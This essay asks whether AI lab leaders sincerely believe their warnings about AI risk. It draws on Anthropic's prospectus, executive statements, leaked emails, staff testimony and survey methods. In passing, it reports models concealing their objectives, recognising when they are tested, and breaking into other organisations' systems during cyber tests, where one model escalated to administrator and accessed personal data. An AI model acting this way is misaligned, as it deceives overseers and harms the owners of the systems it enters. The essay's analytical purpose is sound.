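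Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said its models now do a growing share of its safety research, which misaligned behaviour could undermine. In a September draft that Reuters saw, described in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

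Anthropic also warned that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. If so, liability can't achieve everything Zuckerberg expects of it.

The prospectus and Amodei's essays differ most on the speed of development. In September he said publicly that he was alarmed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that this process is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

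Both accounts can be sincere, since an alarmed lab may keep racing until a rule slows every lab down. But someone who read only the essay probably wouldn't have guessed how much Anthropic's revenue depends on what its chief executive fears.

Anthropic had already had to explain a similar tension when it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company answered that his call was about future models able to automate AI research completely, not the models it was selling. That answer narrows the original warning considerably, though the essay did discuss AI that builds AI at length.

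### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important or left out something it needed to include. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. In 1995 Congress protected many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. A company going public relies instead on a court-made rule that a specific warning can defeat the claim that an optimistic forecast misled buyers.

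A rough calculation shows how strongly this favours disclosure. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total. If an AI incident halved the share price, buyers who still held their shares would lose about $40.7 billion. If the company's lawyers put the chance of that at one in a thousand and assumed the buyers would win in court, they would expect leaving out the warning to cost about $41 million. Including it costs very little, because anyone interested in the shares had already heard Amodei's views. The lawyers would therefore include the warning whether they thought the chance was 0.1% or 20%.

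The diagnostic ratio of such a warning is close to 1. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company would print the warning 99% of the time if its managers took the danger seriously and 90% of the time if they didn't. Printing it would then favour the explanation that they take the danger seriously by a ratio of only 1.1. Leaving it out would favour the explanation that they don't by a ratio of 10.

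The State of AI, a small news site, draws a different conclusion from the same law. It argues that for years Anthropic could talk about extinction with few consequences, to stand out from other labs, whereas a risk factor is a legal statement the company can be held liable for. The site is right that the penalty has changed, but that penalty falls mainly on omitting risks and on false reassurance, so it gives a company no reason to tone down a warning it doesn't believe.

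Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why a company would mention human extinction, because no shareholder could sue afterward. One reason to mention it is that Amodei, according to Nolan, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had omitted the subject and the shares had later collapsed after a serious incident, the buyers' lawyers would have cited that figure in court. The warning therefore partly repeats his earlier statements and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

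By the same reasoning, SpaceX's prospectus may be more revealing. SpaceX owns xAI and went public in June. Hindustan Times reports that its prospectus gave about 38 of 277 pages to risk factors, or 14%, half of Anthropic's 28%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". If she is right, SpaceX gave its investors no comparable warning, although Musk had been giving the public one for more than ten years. This may have an innocent explanation, because SpaceX listed before the July break-out and earns much of its money from rockets and satellites. Still, such an omission should lower a listener's confidence that Musk's companies act on his stated fears.

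We can learn much less from the length of a risk section. Mills reports that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but Quantinuum's ran to 50,400, though it builds quantum computers and nobody thinks it sees them as a threat to humanity. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

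### Extreme or played down?

Mills called Anthropic's warnings the "wildest" in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

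Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Mills compared the document with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared it with the danger as he sees it. To find slant, it is more useful to compare it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, and here Mowshowitz has a point. Amodei gives a probability of 10% to 25%, whereas the prospectus's "could pose" would be just as true at one in a million. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers, as though it were passing on other people's worry, but Nolan found that it also acknowledged such concern "within our organization".

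However, a cautious lawyer would have made the same changes to an honest draft, because a specific number is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than the word "could". The soft wording is therefore weak evidence that Amodei wanted investors to worry less than he does, just as the warning itself is weak evidence that he worries at all. The draft that Reuters saw also omitted any figure for spending on safety. This would look more like concealment if Anthropic hadn't disclosed a related figure publicly that month. It reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July.

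The sceptical Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) takes a middle view that seems about right, treating the prospectus as fairly typical of its kind but going a little further than usual. Anthropic declined to answer the columnist's questions, citing the rules that restrict what a company may say while it is selling shares. Critics who noticed Anthropic becoming more guarded in October should allow for those rules before concluding that anyone's beliefs had changed.

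### The break-outs, as told to three audiences

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic then reassured investors, in what may be the prospectus's most informative sentence, that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

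The law punishes false reassurance, so a company would take a serious risk by printing that sentence if its own logs contradicted it. "Found no evidence" could still be true if the investigation was poor. But the sentence is better evidence of what Anthropic believed about those incidents than any number of warnings about risks to humanity.

Anthropic had made a stronger claim to Congress, in a letter saying that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. The letter is the subject of one of the complaints by Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

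Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents came from a set-up error. This is close to LeCun's explanation of OpenAI's July break-out, which also blamed the test environment. In public, however, Amodei had used that break-out as a warning about misaligned agents and had mentioned Anthropic's cases alongside it.

The incidents may have differed. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had given them, and Anthropic may have had good reason to think that its models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. A strategic explanation is also possible, because a company that might face hearings over its own break-outs has a reason to describe them mildly. But the letter fits badly with the theory that Anthropic frightens legislators to get rules, because Anthropic had a frightening example of its own and told Congress not to read too much into it.

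### What Amodei told investors aloud

In September, Amodei told a general television audience that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)). Two months later, when he was selling shares, he promised investors in a video "an age of miracles" if the company did things right, and said it must manage the risks carefully (Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026)). At a bank event on the Friday before the listing, he said "we're very paranoid" about safety (Gomez, *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*). Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* and WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* cover his remarks on the day trading began.

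| When and to whom | On danger | On pace or benefits |
|---|---|---|
| September, television viewers | The industry "lied" about the risks | "We need to slow down" |
| 26 October, the prospectus | AI could pose existential risks | Safety measures could slow Anthropic relative to rivals |
| 10 November, video for investors | Anthropic must manage the risks carefully | "An age of miracles" |
| 13 November, bank event | "We're very paranoid" | Ever larger markets, such as scientific research |
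| 19 November, first day of trading | Hazards include loss of control | "We will pace the training and deployment" |

Amodei mentioned danger to every audience, but how much he said about it and the point he used it to make varied. He presented it to viewers as a reason to slow down. He told investors at the bank that safety had led Anthropic to focus on business customers, a focus he called "synergistic" with safety. These statements don't show that he gave one group a lower probability of danger than another, and a shift of emphasis is hard to convert into log-odds.

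His medical promises are more likely to be slanted. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic quotes the video's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". In August Amodei had written that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. He was objecting to how the promise sounds, and didn't call it false. He had also made similar predictions in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, long before the share sale. So he probably didn't invent the claim for investors, but he gave them a version without many of the usual qualifications.

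Three days after the video appeared, he told the bank's guests that Anthropic tends to "under promise and over deliver" and wouldn't go around announcing which problems it was going to solve. Both statements were for investors, so a change of audience can't explain the contradiction. People who talk for a living contradict themselves unintentionally fairly often, so a test that counts every mismatch as slant will overcount it.

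On the first day of trading, Amodei said "unequivocally" that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. That was firmer than anything Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus. A buyer who sues over a spoken promise generally has to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless, which isn't required in a suit over a prospectus. So Amodei made the stronger promise where it was harder to sue over successfully. Slant could explain this, but so could a lawyer keeping an honest promise out of the prospectus because nobody can guarantee it.

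He also told CNBC that Anthropic had been driving at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and might choose 90. WPXI mentions a recent METR report that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If 60 stands for last year's speed, the current speed would be 120. The comparison is loose because he gave no dates, but it shows how outsiders could use measurements to check a promise about pace.

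### What they said before there was a company

The speaker's stake also changes over time. In October 2013, Amodei joined a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI. In 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell. He said in an interview that year that he could see no reason in principle why an AI with general abilities couldn't destroy humanity.

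Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk had written in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

As Alexander argues, the labs' leaders can't have invented warnings this old for a share sale in 2026. But old warnings don't show what the speakers believe now, since a person can change his mind and keep repeating a warning he is known for. They also don't show that anyone's current figure is honest, since someone who sincerely believes 5% may find it useful to say 20%.

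Amodei's warnings became louder as his company grew. He said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* in 2025 that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems became more powerful. Anthropic was worth $61 billion then and about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares. Both his explanation and the theory that warnings help the company predict louder warnings over those years, so the timing can't distinguish between them.

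Altman is a clearer case of someone whose statements changed with the audience. When he testified before a Senate committee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, then told the senators that Altman's worst fear wasn't unemployment and that Altman hadn't said what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His belief probably hadn't changed much in two weeks, so he seems to have understated it to the senators, who could regulate him.

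The lab leaders who are reassuring about AI risk have consistent records too. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Meta didn't begin releasing its Llama models until 2023, so he can't have adopted the view to protect them. But he was already running a company that depended on AI, so he has never spoken about it without a stake.

LeCun has the stronger record. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued in public that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even as Meta spent heavily on building them. This was awkward for his employer, which is good evidence that he meant it. His calm about rogue agents rests largely on the same opinion. He has kept both views since leaving, but he now runs a company that profits from them.

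The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* mentions that Huang has resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. If he also sold his shares and still put the danger at zero, that would be better evidence that he believes it than anything he said while running the company.

In December 2024, Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviewed what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all acknowledged the risk, but the typical head of a technology giant described AI as overwhelmingly beneficial, with risks that weren't so bad. Lovely argues that if talk of extinction served the industry, more of these executives would have joined in. This is a good argument against an industry-wide plot, but it is weaker evidence about a young lab, which may gain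 from seeming both powerful and careful in a way that an established seller of phones or advertising wouldn't.

### Emails and closed doors

Private messages that the senders never expected to become public are the closest thing to a record of what they believed. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of these public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email supports his sincerity, because he treated AI as something people might want to stop when he had no public audience to impress. It also shows that he had a competitive motive from the start.

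In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He worried that the structure they were negotiating could give Musk absolute control of a general AI, and reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". So the founders privately feared that AI would be immensely powerful, but in this exchange they worried more about who would control it than about an agent escaping control. Someone can fear that a person will misuse a powerful AI and still doubt that the AI would escape.

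One email does show a gap between what a lab said in public and its private reasons. OpenAI had presented itself as a lab that would share its work. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The gap was about openness, not the level of danger, and Sutskever favored becoming less open partly because an unscrupulous group might use published work to build an unsafe AI. But the email shows that the people who ran a leading lab could choose a public position partly for its effect on an audience.

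OpenAI published some of these emails in 2024 to answer Musk's accusations, and lawyers on each side of the lawsuit file the messages that help their client. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the alarming emails how many calm ones were never released.

Much less is known about what labs tell officials in private. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that Anthropic talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when it talks to government. Samin gives no transcript or date and invites readers to ask the officials themselves, so the allegation can be checked but is not yet evidence.

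A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is better evidence. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's AI system. Mowshowitz considers it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. We might expect a company that feared catastrophe within a year to want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. But the company might also distrust this government, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February. The draft therefore shows which policy Anthropic prefers, but not what it believes about the risk.

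### What staff say

Employees can undercut a lab's public reading of safety results if they privately disagree with it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September set off the public argument, had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. NDTV reported that he left before he owned his shares outright. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the listing made nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees millionaires, so he probably gave up a lot of money.

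Giving up his shares makes it hard to dismiss him as part of a sales campaign. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone who expects to die within ten years, or who has an equally good offer elsewhere, loses little by giving up shares. The State of AI reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. This is more credible than the same statement from a current employee would be, because he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives and had no reason to flatter it.

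Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who was still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Dagens PS reports that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at over 10%. This is compatible with Amodei's 10% to 25%, although Amodei gave no time frame. On this evidence, the level of risk that Anthropic's chief executive states in public doesn't seem to differ from what his safety staff believe. But the views of two people who chose to speak don't show what the median researcher believes, let alone the median employee.

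Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of this might be "PR and marketing" before the share sales. That explanation could apply to a researcher who stays and holds shares, but it fits Coxon poorly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the same posts as a problem for the lawyers preparing the share sale, who would have to word a risk factor like that.

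The worry inside Anthropic is also older than the listing. The journalist Kevin Roose spent time there in 2023 and wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that dread was "a dominant theme" of his conversations. He compared himself to a food writer at a restaurant where the staff only wanted to discuss food poisoning. Anthropic's employees knew they were speaking to a reporter, and the company had let him in. Anthropic also recruits people who already fear AI, so their dread shows that they were sincere, but not that they were right.

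Nobody has gathered similar testimony about extinction from Meta or Nvidia. Engineers at these companies may be worried but keep quiet, or worried engineers may never have applied to work there.

### The ExxonMobil standard

The best-documented case of a company that knew one thing and said another comes from the oil industry. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every forecast of global warming they could find in 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by ExxonMobil researchers. They compared these forecasts, which dated from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that scientists later measured.

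Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming the climate wouldn't change. The company's forecasts averaged 72%, while the forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

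Meanwhile, the company was casting doubt on the science in public. In 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement headed "Unsettled Science". Supran and Oreskes measured the gap in a 2017 study by sorting documents according to their audience.

| Type of document | Share acknowledging that humans are warming the planet |
|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Paid newspaper advertisements written like editorials | 12% |

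The shares count only documents that took a position on the question. This is the strongest form of the test that compares what a company tells different audiences. ExxonMobil objected that many of the early advertisements came from Mobil and the early internal documents from Exxon, which merged only in 1999. The objection was reasonable, because one company's advertisements can't show that another company contradicted its own scientists. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 with an analysis that separated the companies and found that each had misled the public. A similar problem arises when critics compare Amodei's essays with Altman's emails, or treat "the labs" as one speaker.

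The 2023 study still doesn't show whether a company's executives believed its scientists' forecasts. An executive who read accurate forecasts might have persuaded himself that they were wrong, but he couldn't claim that his own staff had no evidence.

Nobody could yet do such a study of an AI lab. Supran and colleagues had decades of numerical forecasts, many of them from documents that ExxonMobil hadn't selected for publication. The public record of the labs' private views consists of some emails from a lawsuit, a few leaks and a handful of personal estimates. A forecast of extinction also can't be checked against anything like a temperature record. And nobody can say in advance whether a lab's staff would be more or less worried than its public statements suggest. ExxonMobil's scientists were more alarmed than the company was in its advertisements. An archive might show the same of Meta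 or Nvidia, but it might show that Anthropic's engineers are calmer than its chief executive is in his essays.

Break-outs are more promising because people can count them. If a lab's staff recorded each quarter how many break-outs they expected and how much damage, an outside evaluator could later compare those forecasts with events and with the lab's public statements. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he feared a huge botnet within six to twelve months. An evaluator could start with any estimates that Anthropic's security staff wrote down that month, which would show whether they expected one too.

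## How much of the public disagreement is real?

Outsiders rarely see a lab's internal forecasts, so they usually judge how far the labs disagree by what their leaders say in public. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, while Huang has put the chance that 2030 will be the end of the world at zero. The distance between two public positions is their *stated polarization*, and the distance between the beliefs behind them is their *real polarization*. If we measure both in log-odds, they differ only by slant:

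**stated gap = real gap + difference in slant**

That difference can widen the gap, close it or leave it alone, as the invented labs in this table show.

| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Real gap | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Believes 6%, says 20% | Believes 6%, says 2% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Both take a popular position | Believes 30%, says 10% | Believes 1%, says 10% | 3.7 | 0 |
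| Both double the odds | Believes 10%, says 18% | Believes 1%, says 2% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| The calmer-sounding lab is more worried | Believes 3%, says 10% | Believes 8%, says 1% | 1.0, with B more worried | 2.4, with A more worried |

Whether public statements overstate or understate a disagreement has to be argued separately for each pair of speakers. Amodei and Huang probably have opposed interests, so they may well disagree less than their public statements suggest. But if Mowshowitz is right that Amodei plays down the danger, they could disagree more. Amodei and Altman had similar interests, and their agreement that labs should "pace the frontier" may hide a large difference in how much danger they see.

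Disagreement is even harder to see in shared documents. On 29 September, 11 days after Huang's interview, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could sign it whatever its leaders believed. The signatures therefore don't show that Amodei and Huang had settled their differences since the interview.

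Even a sincere signature shows only that a belief passed some threshold. Suppose lab leaders sign a warning if they put the risk at 5% or more. Leaders at 6% and 50% would both sign, and a leader at 4% would not. The two signatories are 2.8 apart in log-odds, while the leaders at 6% and 4% are only 0.4 apart. A newspaper would still report the dispute as one between signatories and non-signatories.

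### Who speaks and who gets quoted

Public statements come from a small and unusual group of people. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and only a few, such as Coxon and Hubinger, are known for their own views. The others may stay quiet because they fear for their jobs or think their opinions are too ordinary to announce. Reporters then choose which of the people who speak to quote, and "0% chance" makes a better headline than "perhaps 4%".

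As a rough illustration, suppose beliefs at every company follow the same bell curve in log-odds, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 1.5. Two researchers picked at random would typically differ by about 1.7 in log-odds, for example 2% and 11%. If a reporter interviews 20 researchers and quotes only the most and least alarmed, those two will differ by about 5.6 on average, or roughly 46% and 0.3%. If they work for different companies, readers may think that the companies disagree.

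Selection can also hide disagreement. When only the chief executive speaks publicly, a company seems to have a single opinion even if its staff range from terrified to indifferent.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists also have to tell sincere answers from strategic ones when they survey voters. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, but in a national survey that year, only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. Some Democrats may not have known it had fallen. Others may have known but not wanted to credit Ronald Reagan, the Republican president. Giving an answer that shows one's side instead of one's belief is called *expressive responding*, or cheerleading. Paying people for correct answers is a way to detect it, because payment gives those who know a fact a reason to admit it without informing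 those who don't.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments of this kind, one in a 2008 national survey and one online in 2012. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half. When the online experiment also paid some people a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. To see why, suppose a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 30 cents (invented amounts). Someone whose best guess has a 25% chance of being right earns more on average by admitting ignorance. Without that option, he has to guess and may just give his party's line.

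Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked national samples about figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. In total, 618 people completed the survey in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. The researchers paid some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 they gave others only a message that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage wrong in the opposite way.

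| Surveys | Bias with no incentive | Bias when paid | Bias when asked to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2008 together | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | Not tested in 2004 |
| 2008 alone | 9.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |

The 5.4-point fall in the combined surveys had a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. The appeal for accuracy worked about as well as the money did, which suggests that many people had been answering without much thought more than defending something they knew was false. Incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics. They largely removed the bias among the well informed, who were the most biased when unpaid. Incentives had only about half as much effect when the question mentioned President George W. Bush, although that difference could be due to chance.

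*Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar, 2021) found much less cheerleading. According to *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020), 2,700 people in the study judged statements such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election" true or false. Before each answer, they chose an article to read from one of five sources, some of them partisan. The reward was 50 cents for each correct answer, according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab. The payment narrowed the partisan divide only slightly and did not affect which sources people chose.

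A follow-up, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, repeated the design in July 2020 with questions about COVID-19, when a wrong belief could endanger the person holding it. Among 1,447 partisans, unpaid Democrats and Republicans differed by an average of 29 percentage points in how often they answered correctly. A reward of 25 cents raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, and a reward of $1 raised it by 3 points. On subjects such as immigration and climate change, the gap between unpaid partisans was 32 points. The 25-cent reward raised the share of correct answers on those subjects by 5 points, and the $1 reward raised it by 4.

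The experiments probably got different results partly because they asked about different things. Someone who follows the news may have seen the unemployment rate and be able to recall it for a dollar. On voter fraud and COVID-19 treatments, each party's media told a different story, so many people weren't hiding a more accurate belief. Participants could also read one of those stories just before answering, and the partisan articles sometimes left out the fact in question. The true-or-false format didn't allow "don't know", the option that gave Bullock and colleagues their largest reduction in the partisan gap. The parties may also have grown further apart between 2004 and 2020.

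Payment is an imperfect test of belief. It rewards people for guessing what the researchers will mark as correct, so a voter who thinks the government falsifies its statistics can give the official figure and take the money. That would make sincere disagreement look like cheerleading. But someone who would give up a dollar to annoy the other party will look sincere when he isn't.

Prior and colleagues found that paying voters for correct answers cut the gap between partisans in half, but this does not show how much of the public gap between two labs is real. Cheerleading pushes partisans' answers apart, while the labs' slants may push theirs together, in which case the real gap is larger than the public one. A dollar or two can outweigh the moment's satisfaction voters get from cheering for their party, whereas lab leaders may have billions of dollars depending on what they say. Much of the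 voters' bias also disappeared when researchers asked them to take care, but lawyers and press officers have usually already reviewed a chief executive's statement about extinction carefully. Finally, researchers could pay voters for correct answers only because they knew the unemployment rate, and nobody knows the correct chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Researchers with less to sell

Surveys of people who gain little from either interpretation of safety results can show how much honest disagreement to expect. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its 2024 survey, published in September 2026, covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. A majority gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similar outcome, and 72% thought the field should give safety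 research a higher priority.

A majority above 10% doesn't show how widely the answers varied. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread for the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers answered the same kind of question. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5%, and some very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

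Huang's zero and Amodei's 10% to 25% both fall within that range. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. Two of these researchers picked at random would have about an even chance of being on opposite sides of that threshold. Sincere disagreement would therefore be enough to explain such a split between two lab leaders, though one or both could still be slanting their estimates.

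Researchers can also be hopeful and frightened at once. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So Amodei does not contradict himself when he promises investors enormous benefits from AI and also warns of extinction.

The surveys have several weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, and people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Researchers who know how to build a model aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects on the world. Changing the wording moved the share of answers above 10% by 13 points, so we can't be sure that the majority in 2024 reflects growing alarm.

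Survey designers may also have an interest in the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the 2023 survey to the concerns of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity, and cites critics who think this focus distracts from present harms. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys' lead researcher replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust her methods are. The choice of question affects the average answer most. Using it to produce a spread from 0% to 70% would be harder, because anyone promoting a single message would want the answers to agree.

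Asking AI models wouldn't give a neutral answer, partly because their developers include the labs whose sincerity is in doubt. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflected the models' training data, including published surveys, and their developers' training choices.

### Eight weeks of argument

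Survey respondents might disagree so widely because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or so ahead. For eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read background material, questioned one another and looked for the specific points that caused their disagreement.

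After eight weeks of argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap shrank from about 5.8 to 5.3, still more than twice the gap between the invented labs that report 20% and 2%. The institute had chosen people from opposite camps, so the gap isn't typical of researchers. But the participants had no chips or models to sell, and most of their disagreement remained.

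They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. The best one was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were much closer on the next thousand years, with the worried group giving a 40% chance to a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics giving 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world can change, and neither side could name a near-term event that would settle it.

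In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior, reason by Bayes' rule and know each other's current probabilities can't go on disagreeing. The participants knew each other's probabilities and still disagreed, so at least one of the other conditions must have failed. They may have started with different priors or doubted the other side's reasoning, neither of which is dishonest. When Amodei and LeCun repeat the same arguments month after month, their failure to persuade each other is therefore poor evidence that either is pretending. It doesn't prove sincerity either, because someone who chose his reading for its effect would also refuse to move.

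The study can't rule out motivated belief, because the specialists had built their careers around the danger and the superforecasters had a reputation for keeping calm.

### Asking the staff in secret

Nobody has published a survey that compares the beliefs of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. An outside organisation could ask them all the same question about AI risk and publish the answers by company. If the median Meta employee put the risk at 8% while Meta's leaders sounded unconcerned, readers would know that many employees didn't share the company's public position. Readers would also learn something if Anthropic's safety staff put the risk at 2%, because that would show that they didn't share Amodei's public position.

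Employees would have to trust that their employer couldn't identify them. Statisticians have a method for this called *randomized response*. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether the employee puts the risk at 10% or more, and 60% of the staff answer "yes". About 50% would have said so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who told the truth, so about a fifth of that half, and therefore about 20% of the whole staff, hold that belief. A "yes" doesn't show what any one employee believes, because the coin may have decided it. This makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 10 points for 400 replies, compared with 4 points if everyone had answered directly.

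Prior and colleagues' results suggest that the question should ask for accuracy, give the event and the date, and not mention Amodei or the president. Employees who own shares would still have a reason to protect the company, but one answer in 400 barely affects the result, so few would gain much by lying unless they coordinated. Small teams are a harder problem, because if xAI still has only two or three people working on safety, no survey could report their answers without exposing them.

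### Scoring forecasts of events people will live to see

A survey can show what people say in secret, and a scored forecast can give them a reason to report their beliefs accurately. The usual penalty, called the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a lab's head of security privately believes there is a 20% chance of another break-out in the next six months. If she reports 20%, her expected penalty is 0.16. If she reports 5% to sound calm, it is 0.1825. Her expected penalty is always lowest when she reports what she believes, and any other forecast adds the square of its difference from that belief, here 0.0225.

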